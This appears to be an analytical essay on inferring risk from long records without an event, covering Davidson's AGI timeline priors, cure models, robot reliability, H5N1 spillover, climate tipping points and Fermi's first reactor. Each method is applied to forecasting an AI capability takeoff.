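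With one virtual success, the successive chances of failure cancel as they did for Laplace, and the chance of success within the next m trials is

m/(N − 1 + n + m).

In Davidson's central case, N is 300, n is 64 and m is 16, which gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%. The estimated chance for a single year falls from 1/300 in 1956 to 1/364 in 2020. Sixty-four failures lower the estimate only slightly because a forecaster who starts at 1/300 already expects success to take about 300 years. The model assumes that the true chance per year is constant, so the falling estimate reflects a change in the forecaster's opinion and doesn't mean that AGI is getting harder to build.

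### Years, researchers and computing power

The fourth input is the definition of a trial, which is the choice of clock. For a clock based on research, Davidson used a standard model of technological progress,

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ,

in which A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how earlier progress affects later work. If φ is below one, as the economic evidence suggests, the level of technology is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is all the researcher-years so far. Every 1% increase in R then raises A by the same percentage. Davidson assumed that each such step has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so he defined a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years.

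He took 4.3% a year as the normal growth rate of a research field and 11% as the rate for AI research, so a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many 1% steps as a year in a normal field. This gives more weight to both past failures and future attempts, and it raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

His computing-power clock counts 1% increases in the largest amount of computation used to develop one AI system. To relate this to research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in that period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. Combined with other estimates, some based on the computation in the human brain and in evolution, this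 clock gave a central forecast of 15%. Part of the rise from 8% comes from a later start time, which removes most of the past failures from the count.

Davidson combined the three clocks, giving each an initial weight and then lowering the weight of any version under which AGI was likely before 2020. His final estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is a good reason to distrust forecasts that it will arrive very soon, but only weak evidence that it is remote. In his framework, a forecast well below 5% requires having believed, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

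### Giving weight to "impossible"

In the basic model, success always comes eventually if the trials continue for ever. To allow for "never", Davidson gave a 20% initial weight to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. If it is impossible, 64 years of failure had a probability of one. If it is possible, with one virtual success, they had a probability of (N − 1)/(N − 1 + 64), which is 0.82 when N is 300. Bayes' rule then gives

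0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82) = 0.23.

The table shows what happens for other first-trial probabilities, with years as trials.

| First-trial probability | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 | AGI by 2036 if possible for certain | AGI by 2036 with the 20% initial weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
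| 1/20 | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

The forecaster who was most optimistic in 1956 ends up assigning a two-thirds probability to AGI being impossible, while the least optimistic one has hardly changed their view. Beyond a certain point, greater early optimism lowers the forecast for 2036. Someone who started at 1/10 now gives AGI a lower chance than someone who started at 1/50, because the failure so far has made them much more confident that AGI is impossible.

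Davidson found the figures in the bottom rows implausible and took them as a reason to avoid first-trial probabilities above 1/20. Checking a prior against its consequences is reasonable, and he did it openly, but the modest growth in the weight on "impossible" therefore reflects his choice of prior at least as much as 64 years of evidence. A takeoff sceptic's growing confidence in "never" depends on a prior in the same way, so the sceptic should say how soon they would have expected a takeoff if one were possible.

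### What counts as a first trial?

In the LessWrong discussion of *Grokking Semi-informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, one commenter accepted repeated trials as a rough model but objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Another commenter pointed to Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of plant materials as light bulb filaments, each as likely to work as the next. The objector replied that this describes only the last stage of the invention. Inventors in ancient Greece had no chance of making a light bulb, those in the early eighteenth century perhaps had a slight one, and Edison's version came almost a century after the first research prototype. The result of counting failures therefore depends heavily on when the count starts.

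A third commenter defended Davidson on the ground that he also tried models with changing odds, and that the first-trial probability largely determines the result anyway. Davidson did test a model in which AGI needs several steps in sequence. The chance of success was close to zero in the early years, but after about fifty years it came within a factor of two of the simple model's, because the number of remaining steps is unknown in the sequential model. This answers the complaint about constant odds, but the first-trial probability is still vague, which matters more if it largely determines the result.

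A better reply is that forecasters don't need to identify a first trial. A forecaster who starts in ancient times at 1/100 and counts 139 weighted failures before 1956 is in the same position in 1956 as one who starts then at 1/239. Changing either the start time or the first-trial probability moves the forecaster along the same declining curve. Davidson could choose a position on that curve by asking a more natural question, such as how likely a serious field is to reach its central goal within a century. His first-trial probability of 1/300 corresponds to a 25% chance.

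This reply works less well for takeoff. AGI was the declared aim of a research field with a founding date, and other fields with declared aims offer at least a rough comparison. Takeoff has no such date, so the count of years without takeoff could start in 2016, when researchers used AI to find better training algorithms, with the first model that could write useful code, or at full automation of AI R&D, which has not happened yet. Depending on the starting point, there have been between zero and ten years of failures. There are also no comparable takeoffs from which to estimate the first-trial probability.

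### What has overtaken the numbers

Davidson's 8% estimate for AGI by 2036 is out of date. He calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, his central estimate would fall to 4.6%, and much of that fall comes from having eleven years left instead of sixteen. His central case also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2036. Together with cheaper chips, that meant training compute would rise by a little over four orders of magnitude from GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. By 2023 the largest run used around 10^25 FLOP, so in three years developers had covered about a third of the sixteen-year rise, measured in orders of magnitude.

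The more serious problem is that Davidson's method deliberately ignores all evidence about what AI systems can do. He warned that the framework is of little use to anyone who can measure progress towards the goal directly. In 2021 he listed scientific research among the tasks on which AI was nowhere near human performance. By August 2026 Anthropic was reporting that AI completed 26% of the company's research with only high-level supervision. In his framework, a year like that without AGI counts as one more failed trial, with the same weight as 1957. The formulas are still sound, but forecasters now have much better evidence about AGI than a count of failures.

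### Patients who will never relapse

A more general way to handle "never" comes from cancer research. Some treatments cure some patients completely, so a model in which everyone eventually relapses is wrong for the group. A mixture cure model divides the patients into a cured share π, who will never relapse, and an uncured share 1 − π, who will relapse sooner or later. If S_u(t) is the survival function of the uncured patients, the survival function of the whole group is

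S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S_u(t).

As time passes, S_u(t) falls towards zero and the curve for the group levels off at π.

Doctors cannot tell whether a patient who is still well has been cured or has yet to relapse. Suppose 60% of a large group are still well after five years. One explanation is that the treatment cured half of them and the rest relapse at a constant 27.5% a year. Another is that it cured nobody, and everyone's hazard declines from 14% in the first year to 6% in the fifth. Both explanations predict the same number of relapses in each of the five years, so even data on a million patients over that period would not distinguish them. Under the first, 52% would still be well after ten years and 50.4% after fifteen, whereas under the second, patients could keep relapsing until none were still well.

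Only longer observation helps. Follow-up is sufficient when it lasts beyond the longest time an uncured patient could take to relapse. Nobody knows that time in advance, so statisticians look for a long flat stretch in the survival curve, where no one relapses while many patients are still under observation. Even then, they rely on a medical judgement that the disease does not return after lying dormant for decades. If the study ends while patients are still relapsing, the estimate of π depends mainly on the shape the statistician assumed for S_u.

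### One patient, still well

A takeoff forecaster has only one case to observe, like a study with a single patient who has not relapsed. The share π becomes the prior probability that no capability level will ever set off a takeoff, and S_u is the probability of no takeoff so far if some level eventually will. The likelihood of the record is π + (1 − π) × S_u. This is 0.8 if π is 0.75 and S_u is 0.2, if π is 0.6 and S_u is 0.5, or if π is zero and S_u is 0.8. The record therefore fits the view that takeoff will probably never happen, but would have an early threshold if it did, exactly as well as the view that takeoff is certain and has a late threshold.

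Doctors can estimate S_u from the patients who relapse. No AI system has taken off, so forecasters have to estimate it from theory or from comparisons with other processes. Counting each AI company as a separate patient would not solve this, because the companies use similar methods and chips and hire one another's staff.

Once a forecaster has chosen S_u, they can set F = 1 − S_u in the fruitless-search formula to get the probability of "never". Forecasters who disagree about how much of the dangerous period has passed will therefore disagree about that probability, and more time without a takeoff at the same capability levels would do little to resolve their disagreement.

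Follow-up for takeoff is sufficient once AI has passed the highest level at which a takeoff could plausibly begin and developers have worked there long enough to see one. Someone who expected a takeoff as soon as AI could write useful code has had years of follow-up and should have largely given up that version of the hypothesis. For someone who expects one near full automation of AI R&D, a company at 26% is still early in follow-up, so "never" and "not yet" remain almost indistinguishable, however many lower levels AI has passed without a takeoff.

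### What failure-free operation permits

Safety engineers have the same problem with machines that have never failed. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) studies underwater robots that turn valves and could wreck a pipeline by mistake. It tries to estimate the probability that a robot in an unsafe state goes on to a catastrophic failure. In well-designed systems, this probability may lie between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Just to rule out the higher figure by the usual 5% standard, an operator would need robots to enter the unsafe state about 300,000 times without a catastrophe.

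Catastrophic failures are also missing from the data because engineers normally redesign the robot after one occurs, so the failure no longer describes the machine in use. The remaining data are a run of n exposures without a catastrophe, with likelihood (1 − x)^n. Zhao and colleagues warn that ordinary Bayesian estimates from such data are too optimistic. Statisticians usually choose a prior for mathematical convenience and rely on plentiful data to correct it, but these data contain no failures with which to correct it.

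Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only as much prior belief as he or she can defend. It then considers every prior consistent with that belief and reports the most pessimistic result. For takeoff, suppose a forecaster will commit to only one thing, a probability of at least 20% that the hazard is zero. In the worst case, the other 80% all lies on a single hazard x. After n silent levels, the probability of takeoff at the next level is then

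0.8 × x × (1 − x)^n / [0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − x)^n].

The risk is greatest at an intermediate x, because a very small x adds little danger and a very large one is hard to reconcile with the absence of a takeoff so far. After ten levels without a takeoff, the most dangerous x is about 15%, for which the formula gives a 6.6% chance of a takeoff at the next level. The forecaster can therefore claim that the chance is at most 6.6% without defending any particular prior over the other hazards. After 100 levels without a takeoff, the limit would be 0.7%.

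The claim depends on the initial 20%. A forecaster who gave no weight to low hazards could have put all their probability on a hazard of 99%, and no amount of failure-free operation would change their estimate, because their prior includes no lower hazard. So failure-free operation can strengthen an existing argument for safety but cannot replace one.

For the robots' non-catastrophic faults, Zhao and colleagues use another cautious method, which works with a range of priors and shows when the data conflict with them. Applied to takeoff, it might start with a forecaster who is sure that the hazard per level is between 8% and 10%, and who gives this belief the weight of between five and twenty observed levels. After ten levels without a takeoff, the range falls to between 2.7% and 6.7%. The forecaster now expects less danger, but the range is twice as wide, which shows that the original confidence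 was misplaced.

Both calculations assume that every level has the same hazard, which is a much safer assumption for a robot that repeats a task than for AI. Developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, and a redesign can make old successes irrelevant as well as old failures. Suppose only the two most recent of the ten silent levels resemble the next one closely enough to count. With n equal to 2, the conservative limit rises from 6.6% to 25%. If only the latest level counts, the limit is 38%. And if there is a fixed threshold ahead, the hazard was zero at every level below it, so even a long record at those levels puts no limit on the hazard at the threshold.

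Choosing which levels to count involves a trade-off. When a model closely resembles its successor, the absence of a takeoff is good evidence about the successor, but such closely spaced levels are not independent trials. Models that differ more are closer to independent trials, but each one tells a forecaster less about the next. For either reason, a forecaster who counts every release without a takeoff as a full failure-free trial will set the upper limit on the chance of a takeoff too low.

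## Estimating epidemic risk before an outbreak

Some viruses repeatedly infect people from animals without starting an epidemic, so epidemiologists also have to decide which of these failures count as evidence. They have better data than engineers whose robots have never failed, because many of these viruses spread from the first patient to a few other people before dying out. The sizes of these small outbreaks indicate how close a virus is to causing an epidemic.

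### Chains of infection

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people that one infected person infects in a population without immunity. When R is above one, each generation of cases tends to be larger than the last, and an epidemic can grow. When R is below one, every outbreak eventually dies out.

A chain of infection starts with a spillover, in which a person catches the virus from an animal. That patient infects R other people on average, the next generation contains R² people on average, and so on. The mean size of a chain is therefore

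M = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Multiplying both sides by R gives the same series without its first term, so RM = M − 1, and

M = 1/(1 − R).

If R is 0.5, the average chain contains two people, including the first patient. If R is 0.9, it contains ten, and if R is 0.99, a hundred. A given increase in R therefore adds many more cases near the threshold. Raising R from 0 to 0.5 adds one case to the average chain, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten.

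A virus above the threshold can also die out, because the first few patients may happen to infect nobody. *Modeling spillover dynamics* gives the probability of this as 1/Rⁿ for an outbreak that starts with n infected people in a population that mixes evenly. If R is 2, half of all introductions by a single infected person die out, but the chance of ten in a row doing so is only about one in a thousand. Repeated failures therefore soon become good evidence that R is not that high.

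### Measuring R without an epidemic

Rearranging the formula gives R = 1 − 1/M, so anyone who knows the average size of past chains can estimate R. Because each chain contains exactly one person who caught the virus from an animal, R is also the share of cases caught from another person.

Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, used this to study monkeypox in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Between 1980 and 1984, health workers had traced 209 cases in 125 clusters. Some clusters contained more than one person infected by an animal, so the cases made up 147 chains, each starting with one such person. The other 62 patients had caught the virus from someone else, which gives an R of 62/209, or 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.42. The researchers could therefore establish that monkeypox was well below the epidemic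 threshold without observing an epidemic.

Suppose investigators had recorded only that none of the 147 introductions started an epidemic. By the usual 5% standard, this would rule out a chance of an epidemic above 2% per introduction. But a virus with an R of 0.3 and one with an R of 0.9 would both have produced this record, so the likelihood ratio between them would be one. The sizes of the transmission chains can distinguish the two. If everyone is equally infectious, the probability that a patient infects nobody is e^(−R), which is 0.74 when R is 0.3 and 0.41 when R is 0.9. Ten isolated cases in a row are therefore about 400 times as probable when R is 0.3.

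Some people are more infectious than others, however. In the monkeypox data, most patients infected nobody and a few infected several others, so a run of isolated cases is less surprising even when R is high. With the variation that Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith estimated, the likelihood ratio for ten isolated cases falls from 400 to about 10. Ten isolated cases are still far more informative than the absence of an epidemic alone.

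The same variation between patients affects how large a chain should be before health officials worry. At the 1980s values, the largest of 100 chains has a 95% chance of having fewer than 17 cases and a 99.9% chance of having fewer than 31. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith therefore suggest investigating a chain of 17 cases and treating one of 31 as a near-certain sign that R has risen. A model with less variation would lower these cutoffs to 10 and 16 and cause many false alarms.

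Missed cases can bias the estimate of R in either direction. If health workers overlook patients at random, chains look shorter than they are and the estimate is too low. If they trace every contact once they find a case, they find nearly all of each large chain but miss many small ones entirely, and the estimate is too high. In simulations, the method worked fairly well when health workers found at least 80% of cases, but few surveillance programmes find that many.

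An estimate of R also applies only to the virus and population studied. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith concluded that monkeypox could become endemic in people only if the virus adapted or human society changed significantly. In 2022 a different strain spread around the world, mainly through sexual contact.

### Crossing the threshold during a chain

*The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia, Regoes and colleagues, 2003) showed that a rise in R can make an epidemic much more likely even if R stays below one. A higher R makes chains of infection longer on average, and each additional patient gives the virus another chance to acquire a mutation that takes R above one.

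Suppose the chance of such a mutation is one in a thousand per patient. If nobody infects anyone else, each spillover has a 0.1% chance of producing the dangerous strain. With R at 0.5, the average chain has two patients, so the chance is about 0.2%. With R at 0.9, the average chain has ten patients, so the chance is about 1%. The effect is stronger when the virus needs two mutations in succession. If the strain with only the first mutation has the same R as the original, raising R from 0 to 0.9 makes the double mutation roughly a hundred times more likely, because each step has ten times as many opportunities to occur.

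Whether anyone would notice the virus adapting depends on how much the intermediate mutations help it spread. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, simulated a virus that needs three mutations to spread among people. In their gradual scenario, R rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.9, and then to 2. In their punctuated scenario, R is 0.1 after two mutations and jumps to 2 with the third.

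The gradual virus often caused large outbreaks that died out before the epidemic began, because it spent some time with R at 0.9. The punctuated virus gave almost no warning. In one simulation, 6,173 introductions died out before one caused an epidemic, and only 0.16% of the outbreaks, or about ten, had more than two cases. Arinaminpathy and McLean compared both scenarios with real clusters of bird flu in Indonesia and found that the data fitted either one.

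### A thousand failures of bird flu

H5N1 bird flu first infected people in 1997, in Hong Kong, and has never spread from person to person for long. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 1,005 human cases in 25 countries between January 2003 and 7 October 2026, according to *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam* (Herriman, 2026). Of the 993 cases reported by January 2026, 477 were fatal (WHO, 2026).

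According to a European assessment reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), 76 people in the United States caught H5 bird flu between April 2024 and late November 2026. Forty-six had been exposed to dairy cattle, 24 to poultry farms and three to other animals, while the other three had no known contact with animals. If those last three caught the virus from other people and everyone else caught it from animals, R would be only 3/76, or about 0.04. That figure could be too low, because a farm worker who catches the virus from a colleague will usually also have been near infected cows, and so be counted as an animal case. But the CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) reports no identified spread between people in the United States.

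Many people take this long record as evidence of a biological barrier. If every introduction had the same chance of starting an epidemic, 1,005 introductions without an epidemic would rule out a chance above 0.3% at the 5% significance level. The true number of failed introductions is probably much larger, since mild infections often go unreported. *Host jumps need not be common just because spillover is* (Yuksel and Mideo, 2026) mentions 2017 samples from live bird market workers that showed high levels of exposure.

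Arinaminpathy and McLean argue that most of what can be learned from such a record comes early. They calculated the highest chance of success per introduction at which a run of failures would still be at least 50% likely. This limit is 50% after one failure and 0.7% after a hundred, and they concluded that further failures provide little extra information. H5N1 passed a hundred cases in June 2005. Each new failure adds very little, but together the next 900 lower the limit to 0.07%. That tenfold difference matters a great deal if the virus infects thousands of people a year. No number of failures can lower the limit to zero, so the record can never show that the virus cannot adapt.

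Official assessments rely on more than the number of failures. The joint assessment by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health (FAO/WHO/WOAH, 2026) rates the risk to the global public as low. It draws on contact tracing, virus genomes and laboratory experiments. In those experiments, the strain now spreading most widely has generally failed to pass efficiently between animals through the air. Current viruses would need further genetic changes to spread efficiently between people through the air. The assessment warns that its conclusions "may change rapidly" as new information arrives.

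In autumn 2026, five more people fell ill in Washington and Oregon, and one died. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) calls this the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings, but still rates the risk to the general population as low, as did CDC on 23 November. Preparation can still be worthwhile when the current risk is low. ECDC's *Zoonotic influenza A(H5) vaccination in humans in EU/EEA* (2026) reports that five European countries had started vaccination campaigns by May 2026, usually for groups such as vets and workers who cull infected birds.

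### Which failures count?

More frequent spillovers give a virus more chances to start an epidemic, but they also mean that more past spillovers have failed to start one. Simony and Kennedy (2026), in *Pathogen host jump risk is not predicted by spillover rate*, found that these effects exactly offset each other when the spillover rate is high. A better sign of danger is that a virus has only recently begun to infect people.

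Davidson's formula for repeated trials, m/(N − 1 + n + m), shows why. The number of past spillovers is n, the number expected next year is m, and 1/N is the initial estimate of the chance that a spillover causes an epidemic. The table uses an arbitrary N of 1,000, so only the comparisons between its rows matter.

| Spillovers per year | Years so far | Chance of an epidemic next year |
|---|---|---|
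| 100 | 20 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 2 | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 32% |

After 20 years, a hundredfold difference in the spillover rate hardly changes the risk. The newer viruses are more dangerous at either rate because they have a shorter record of spilling over without causing an epidemic. Yuksel and Mideo note that under some other priors, viruses with low or intermediate spillover rates are the riskiest, but that newer viruses are riskier under all the priors that Simony and Kennedy tried.

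Yuksel and Mideo also ask when a virus counts as new. The H5N1 lineage that infected market workers in 2017 is a different branch from the one now spreading through wild birds, poultry and cattle. If the newer branch is effectively a new virus, most of the 1,005 failures are irrelevant. Counting only the 76 American cases since 2024 raises the upper limit on the chance per introduction from 0.3% to 3.9%. If each of the other 929 failures counts one-tenth as much as a recent one, the limit is 1.8%. Yuksel and Mideo agree with Simony and Kennedy that evolution is unlikely to make past failures completely irrelevant, but nobody knows how much to discount them.

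The conditions in which the virus evolves have also changed. WOAH's *High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza (HPAI) Situation Report 88* (2026) counts 7,860 outbreaks in wild birds in the year to September 2026, up from 1,927 a year earlier. By March 2026, 1,088 American dairy herds had tested positive, and genetic evidence suggests the virus had entered cattle at least four times. Each infected mammal gives the virus a chance to adapt to mammals, and FAO/WHO/WOAH report that mutations associated with this adaptation are more common in viruses from mammals than in viruses from birds.

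The 46 cases in people exposed to dairy cattle are therefore fairly good evidence about whether the strains already in cattle can spread between people. But if those strains come from only four or so jumps into cattle, the cases are much weaker evidence about whether a strain introduced by another jump could.

*Reservoir population ecology, viral evolution and the risk of emerging infectious disease* makes a similar distinction mathematically, calculating the risk of spillover from all the strains in the animal population but the risk of an epidemic only from strains that already have an R above one in people. A long run of spillovers without an epidemic suggests that such strains were rare among the animals that infected people in the past. If the mixture of strains then changes, those spillovers are much weaker evidence about the current risk.

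A virus can fail to spread repeatedly before it causes a pandemic. *Bushmeat Hunting, Deforestation, and Prediction of Zoonotic Disease* cites genetic evidence that HIV may have entered human populations as many as ten times before it spread globally. This does not make an H5N1 pandemic likely, since people remember HIV because it succeeded, and many other viruses have failed without becoming famous. The case for a barrier against H5N1 is strongest when it rests on evidence about how current strains behave, because that evidence would change if a strain acquired the missing mutations.

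### What carries over to AI

The AI counterpart of R is the loop gain, the further improvement that one unit of AI improvement produces in one pass through the feedback loop. The absence of a takeoff is consistent with any loop gain below one, just as the absence of an epidemic is consistent with an R of 0.3 or 0.9. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research can help distinguish between these values. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is therefore more informative than another few months without a takeoff.

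The estimate is also evidence against a fully punctuated path, on which AI would contribute almost nothing to AI research until it reached the takeoff threshold. But it does not show that a takeoff will follow. AI's contribution to research could level off, just as a virus whose R has reached 0.9 may never acquire the last mutation it needs to push R above 1.

Selective reporting by AI companies can distort these measurements in the same ways that missed infections distort estimates of transmission. If companies publicise their most successful uses of AI in research and say little about the rest, outsiders will overestimate the effect, just as health workers overestimate transmission when they find only the large chains of infection. If companies keep their strongest results secret, outsiders will underestimate the effect.

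Evolution below the epidemic threshold also has a parallel in AI research, if a takeoff depends on finding a new method. Even if AI's help only doubled the pace of research, developers would try twice as many ideas each year, and any of those ideas might raise the loop gain above one. An acceleration would therefore bring a takeoff closer even if it could not sustain itself.

Forecasters should also ask whether the obstacle that prevented a takeoff with past AI models will hold back the next one. If the obstacle was the time people needed to check AI's work, and the next model can check its own, the absence of a takeoff so far should be treated as much weaker evidence about that model. Virologists can compare genomes and run experiments to see how a new strain differs from an old one. AI developers can similarly test whether a new model removes an old obstacle, although there is no agreed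 list of the obstacles that matter.

The comparison fails in an important way because AI capability levels are few and ascending, and developers carry the gains from each level to the next. The 147 monkeypox chains could have occurred in any order, and each started with much the same virus. A closer comparison would be a virus whose R was 0.2 at its first spillover, 0.4 at its second, 0.6 at its third and 0.8 at its fourth. All four chains would die out, and someone who only counted failures would feel safer after each one. But the expected chain size would have risen from 1.25 cases to 1.7, 2.5 and then 5, and another increase of 0.2 would bring R to the threshold of 1.

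Even someone who measured the chains might miss the trend. If everyone were equally infectious, there would be a 14% chance that none of the four patients infected anybody, and the record would then contain no sign that R was rising. Epidemiologists can average over many chains at each value of R, but AI developers pass each capability level only once. Developers cannot collect more data once better models have replaced the old ones, so they need to measure AI's effect on research carefully at every level.

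## Thresholds approached in steps: climate tipping points and the first reactor

Global warming and the first nuclear reactor resemble AI development more closely than repeated outbreaks do, because each involves one quantity that rises step by step towards a threshold. Economists who study warming do not know where the threshold is, and often assume that a policymaker can see only whether the climate has already tipped. The physicists who built the reactor in 1942 could measure how close they were to the threshold as they built it.

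### Warming towards an unknown tipping point

A climate tipping point is a level of warming that sets off an abrupt and irreversible change, such as the melting of an ice sheet. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who does not know the temperature at which the climate will tip. The threshold is equally likely to lie in any further tenth of a degree, up to some maximum, and the policymaker learns by watching how the climate responds in each period.

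Let m be the highest temperature reached so far, U the highest temperature at which the threshold could lie, and m′ the next temperature. If the climate has not tipped by m, the threshold must lie between m and U, so

probability of tipping between m and m′ = (m′ − m)/(U − m).

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1°C and 5°C of warming (the numbers are invented). The risk of crossing it in the first half-degree is 0.5/4, or 12.5%. If nothing happens, 3.5 degrees of the range remain, and the risk in the next half-degree is 0.5/3.5, or 14.3%. By the time warming reaches 4°C, the risk from another half-degree is 50%. The calculation is the same as for the desk search, except that the letter is certain to be in the desk. For an uneven prior, if F(m) is the probability that the threshold is at or below m, the risk of going from m to m′ after reaching m safely is [F(m′)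 − F(m)]/[1 − F(m)].

In Lemoine and Traeger's simulations, the possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time and lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

In this kind of model, the policymaker learns more about where the threshold is only when the temperature reaches a new high. Suppose the world warms to 1.5°C without tipping and stays there for fifty years. Every threshold not yet ruled out is above 1.5°C, so fifty years without tipping are certain under all of them, and the likelihood ratio between any two is one. The same is true if the world cools to 1.2°C and then returns to 1.5°C.

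Likewise, if takeoff would start as soon as AI reached some capability threshold, a company that catches up with its rival's best model has tested nothing new, and neither has a developer that spends another year with the same model.

### Thresholds that may already be behind us

An ice sheet can pass its tipping point without showing it at once. Liski and Salanié (2026) point out in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* that Greenland may have passed its threshold in the 1970s or may reach it in the near future, and that nobody can tell which because the ice responds so slowly. They compare this to skating on thinning ice, where the first crack triggers the catastrophe but the skater has some time to turn back before the ice gives way. In their model, however, nobody can see the crack.

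Economists had mostly used two simpler kinds of model. In threshold models like the one above, the absence of a catastrophe so far proves that the current level is safe. In hazard-rate models, a catastrophe has some chance of happening each year, depending on current conditions, and its absence so far gives no information about the risk. Liski and Salanié interpret the second kind as assuming that the catastrophe has already been triggered but has not yet arrived. Their own model includes both as special cases. In it, crossing an unknown threshold triggers the catastrophe, which arrives after a random delay with a constant hazard.

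The probability of silence so far then has two parts:

P(silence) = P(threshold not yet crossed) + P(threshold crossed, but the catastrophe has not arrived).

The second part divided by the total is the probability that an earlier step has already triggered the catastrophe, given that nothing has happened so far. Liski and Salanié call this the legacy of the past. Recent steps contribute a lot to it and old steps contribute little, because the effects of old steps would probably have appeared by now.

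The table applies this to the earlier example, in which an 80% prior is spread evenly over eight levels and AI has reached four of them without a visible takeoff. It assumes that half of all takeoffs would become visible within a year of AI crossing the threshold. In the slow history, AI reached the four levels seven, five, three and one years ago. In the fast one, it reached them twelve, nine, six and three months ago.

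| History | Threshold already crossed | Threshold ahead | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Slow | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Fast | 31% | 46% | 23% |
| Fast, then three years with no new level | 5% | 63% | 32% |

The same four levels without a takeoff raise the probability of "no threshold" from 20% to 30% in the slow history but only to 23% in the fast one. The forecaster in the fast history also gives the next level a lower chance of being the threshold, 12% compared with 17% when there is no delay, but only because an earlier level may already have been the threshold. With a delay, time spent at an old level without a takeoff is also evidence. Three such years after the fast history reduce the probability that AI has already crossed the threshold from 31% to 5%.

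AI's recent history is of the fast kind. In the two years to March 2026, Anthropic's best models passed about half of the doublings in task length between four minutes and a working year. A forecaster might have started with an 80% belief that a takeoff threshold lay in that range, spread evenly over the doublings. If takeoff follows a crossing without delay, its absence lowers that belief to 67%. With the same one-year median delay, and steady progress within each year, the belief falls only to 75%, made up of 50% for a threshold still ahead and 25% for one already crossed. The 25% depends on an invented prior and an assumed delay, so it isn't an estimate of the danger. But it does show that about half of the evidence against a threshold at the levels already passed had not yet come in, because the models had passed them so recently.

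A high legacy can justify taking more risk as well as less. Liski and Salanié consider a pandemic in which infections may trigger the collapse of the health system if they rise past an unknown level. If reducing infections would do little to limit the damage from a collapse already under way, a planner with a high legacy should tolerate more infections and keep the economy running while it can. If doing so would limit the damage a lot, the planner should impose a strict lockdown, wait while months without a collapse lower the legacy, and then let infections rise again, perhaps past their earlier level.

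A pause in AI development would be the counterpart of the lockdown. A pause provides information about the threshold only in a model with delays, where it shows whether the levels already passed were safe. It is most informative just after a period of fast progress. How long the pause would need to be depends on the delay, which nobody has measured for AI. If the delay could be ten years, one year without a takeoff is little evidence that those levels were safe.

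### Fermi's pile

In the autumn of 1942, a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi built Chicago Pile-1 in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The pile was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium embedded in them. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. It plays the same role as R in an epidemic, and the threshold is again one. A bigger pile has a higher k because a smaller share of neutrons escapes through the surface before hitting uranium.

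Fermi's team could find out where the pile would reach k = 1 before it got there. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and a pile below the threshold multiplies them by 1/(1 − k), as in the formula for the size of a chain of infection. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity, A.

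As k approaches one, A rises towards infinity, which is awkward to extrapolate, so the team plotted R²/A, where R is the pile's effective radius. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official US history of the bomb project, explains the reasoning. If the materials were just good enough for an infinitely large pile to reach k = 1, A would grow with R², and R²/A would stay constant. With better materials, R²/A falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size.

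The table gives half of the readings that Fermi (1952) reports in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*. The last column shows the layer at which a straight line through each reading and the one above it reaches zero.

| Layer | Foil activity, A | R²/A | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
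| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer, and the team stopped at the 57th. A simple straight-line extrapolation made with less than half the pile built was within nine layers of the right answer. The error was also on the safe side, because the curve flattened as the pile grew and so each early estimate put the threshold too low. If the curve had steepened, the same method would have put the threshold too high, and the builders would have reached it before they expected to.

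Predictions from theory alone had been less accurate. The most cautious estimates had called for about 76 layers, but the pile reached critical size at three quarters of that height. After 56 layers without a reaction, an onlooker who knew only that the threshold was somewhere in the first 76 layers, and considered each equally likely, would have given the 57th a 5% chance of starting one. The team, which had the foil readings, was almost sure that it would.

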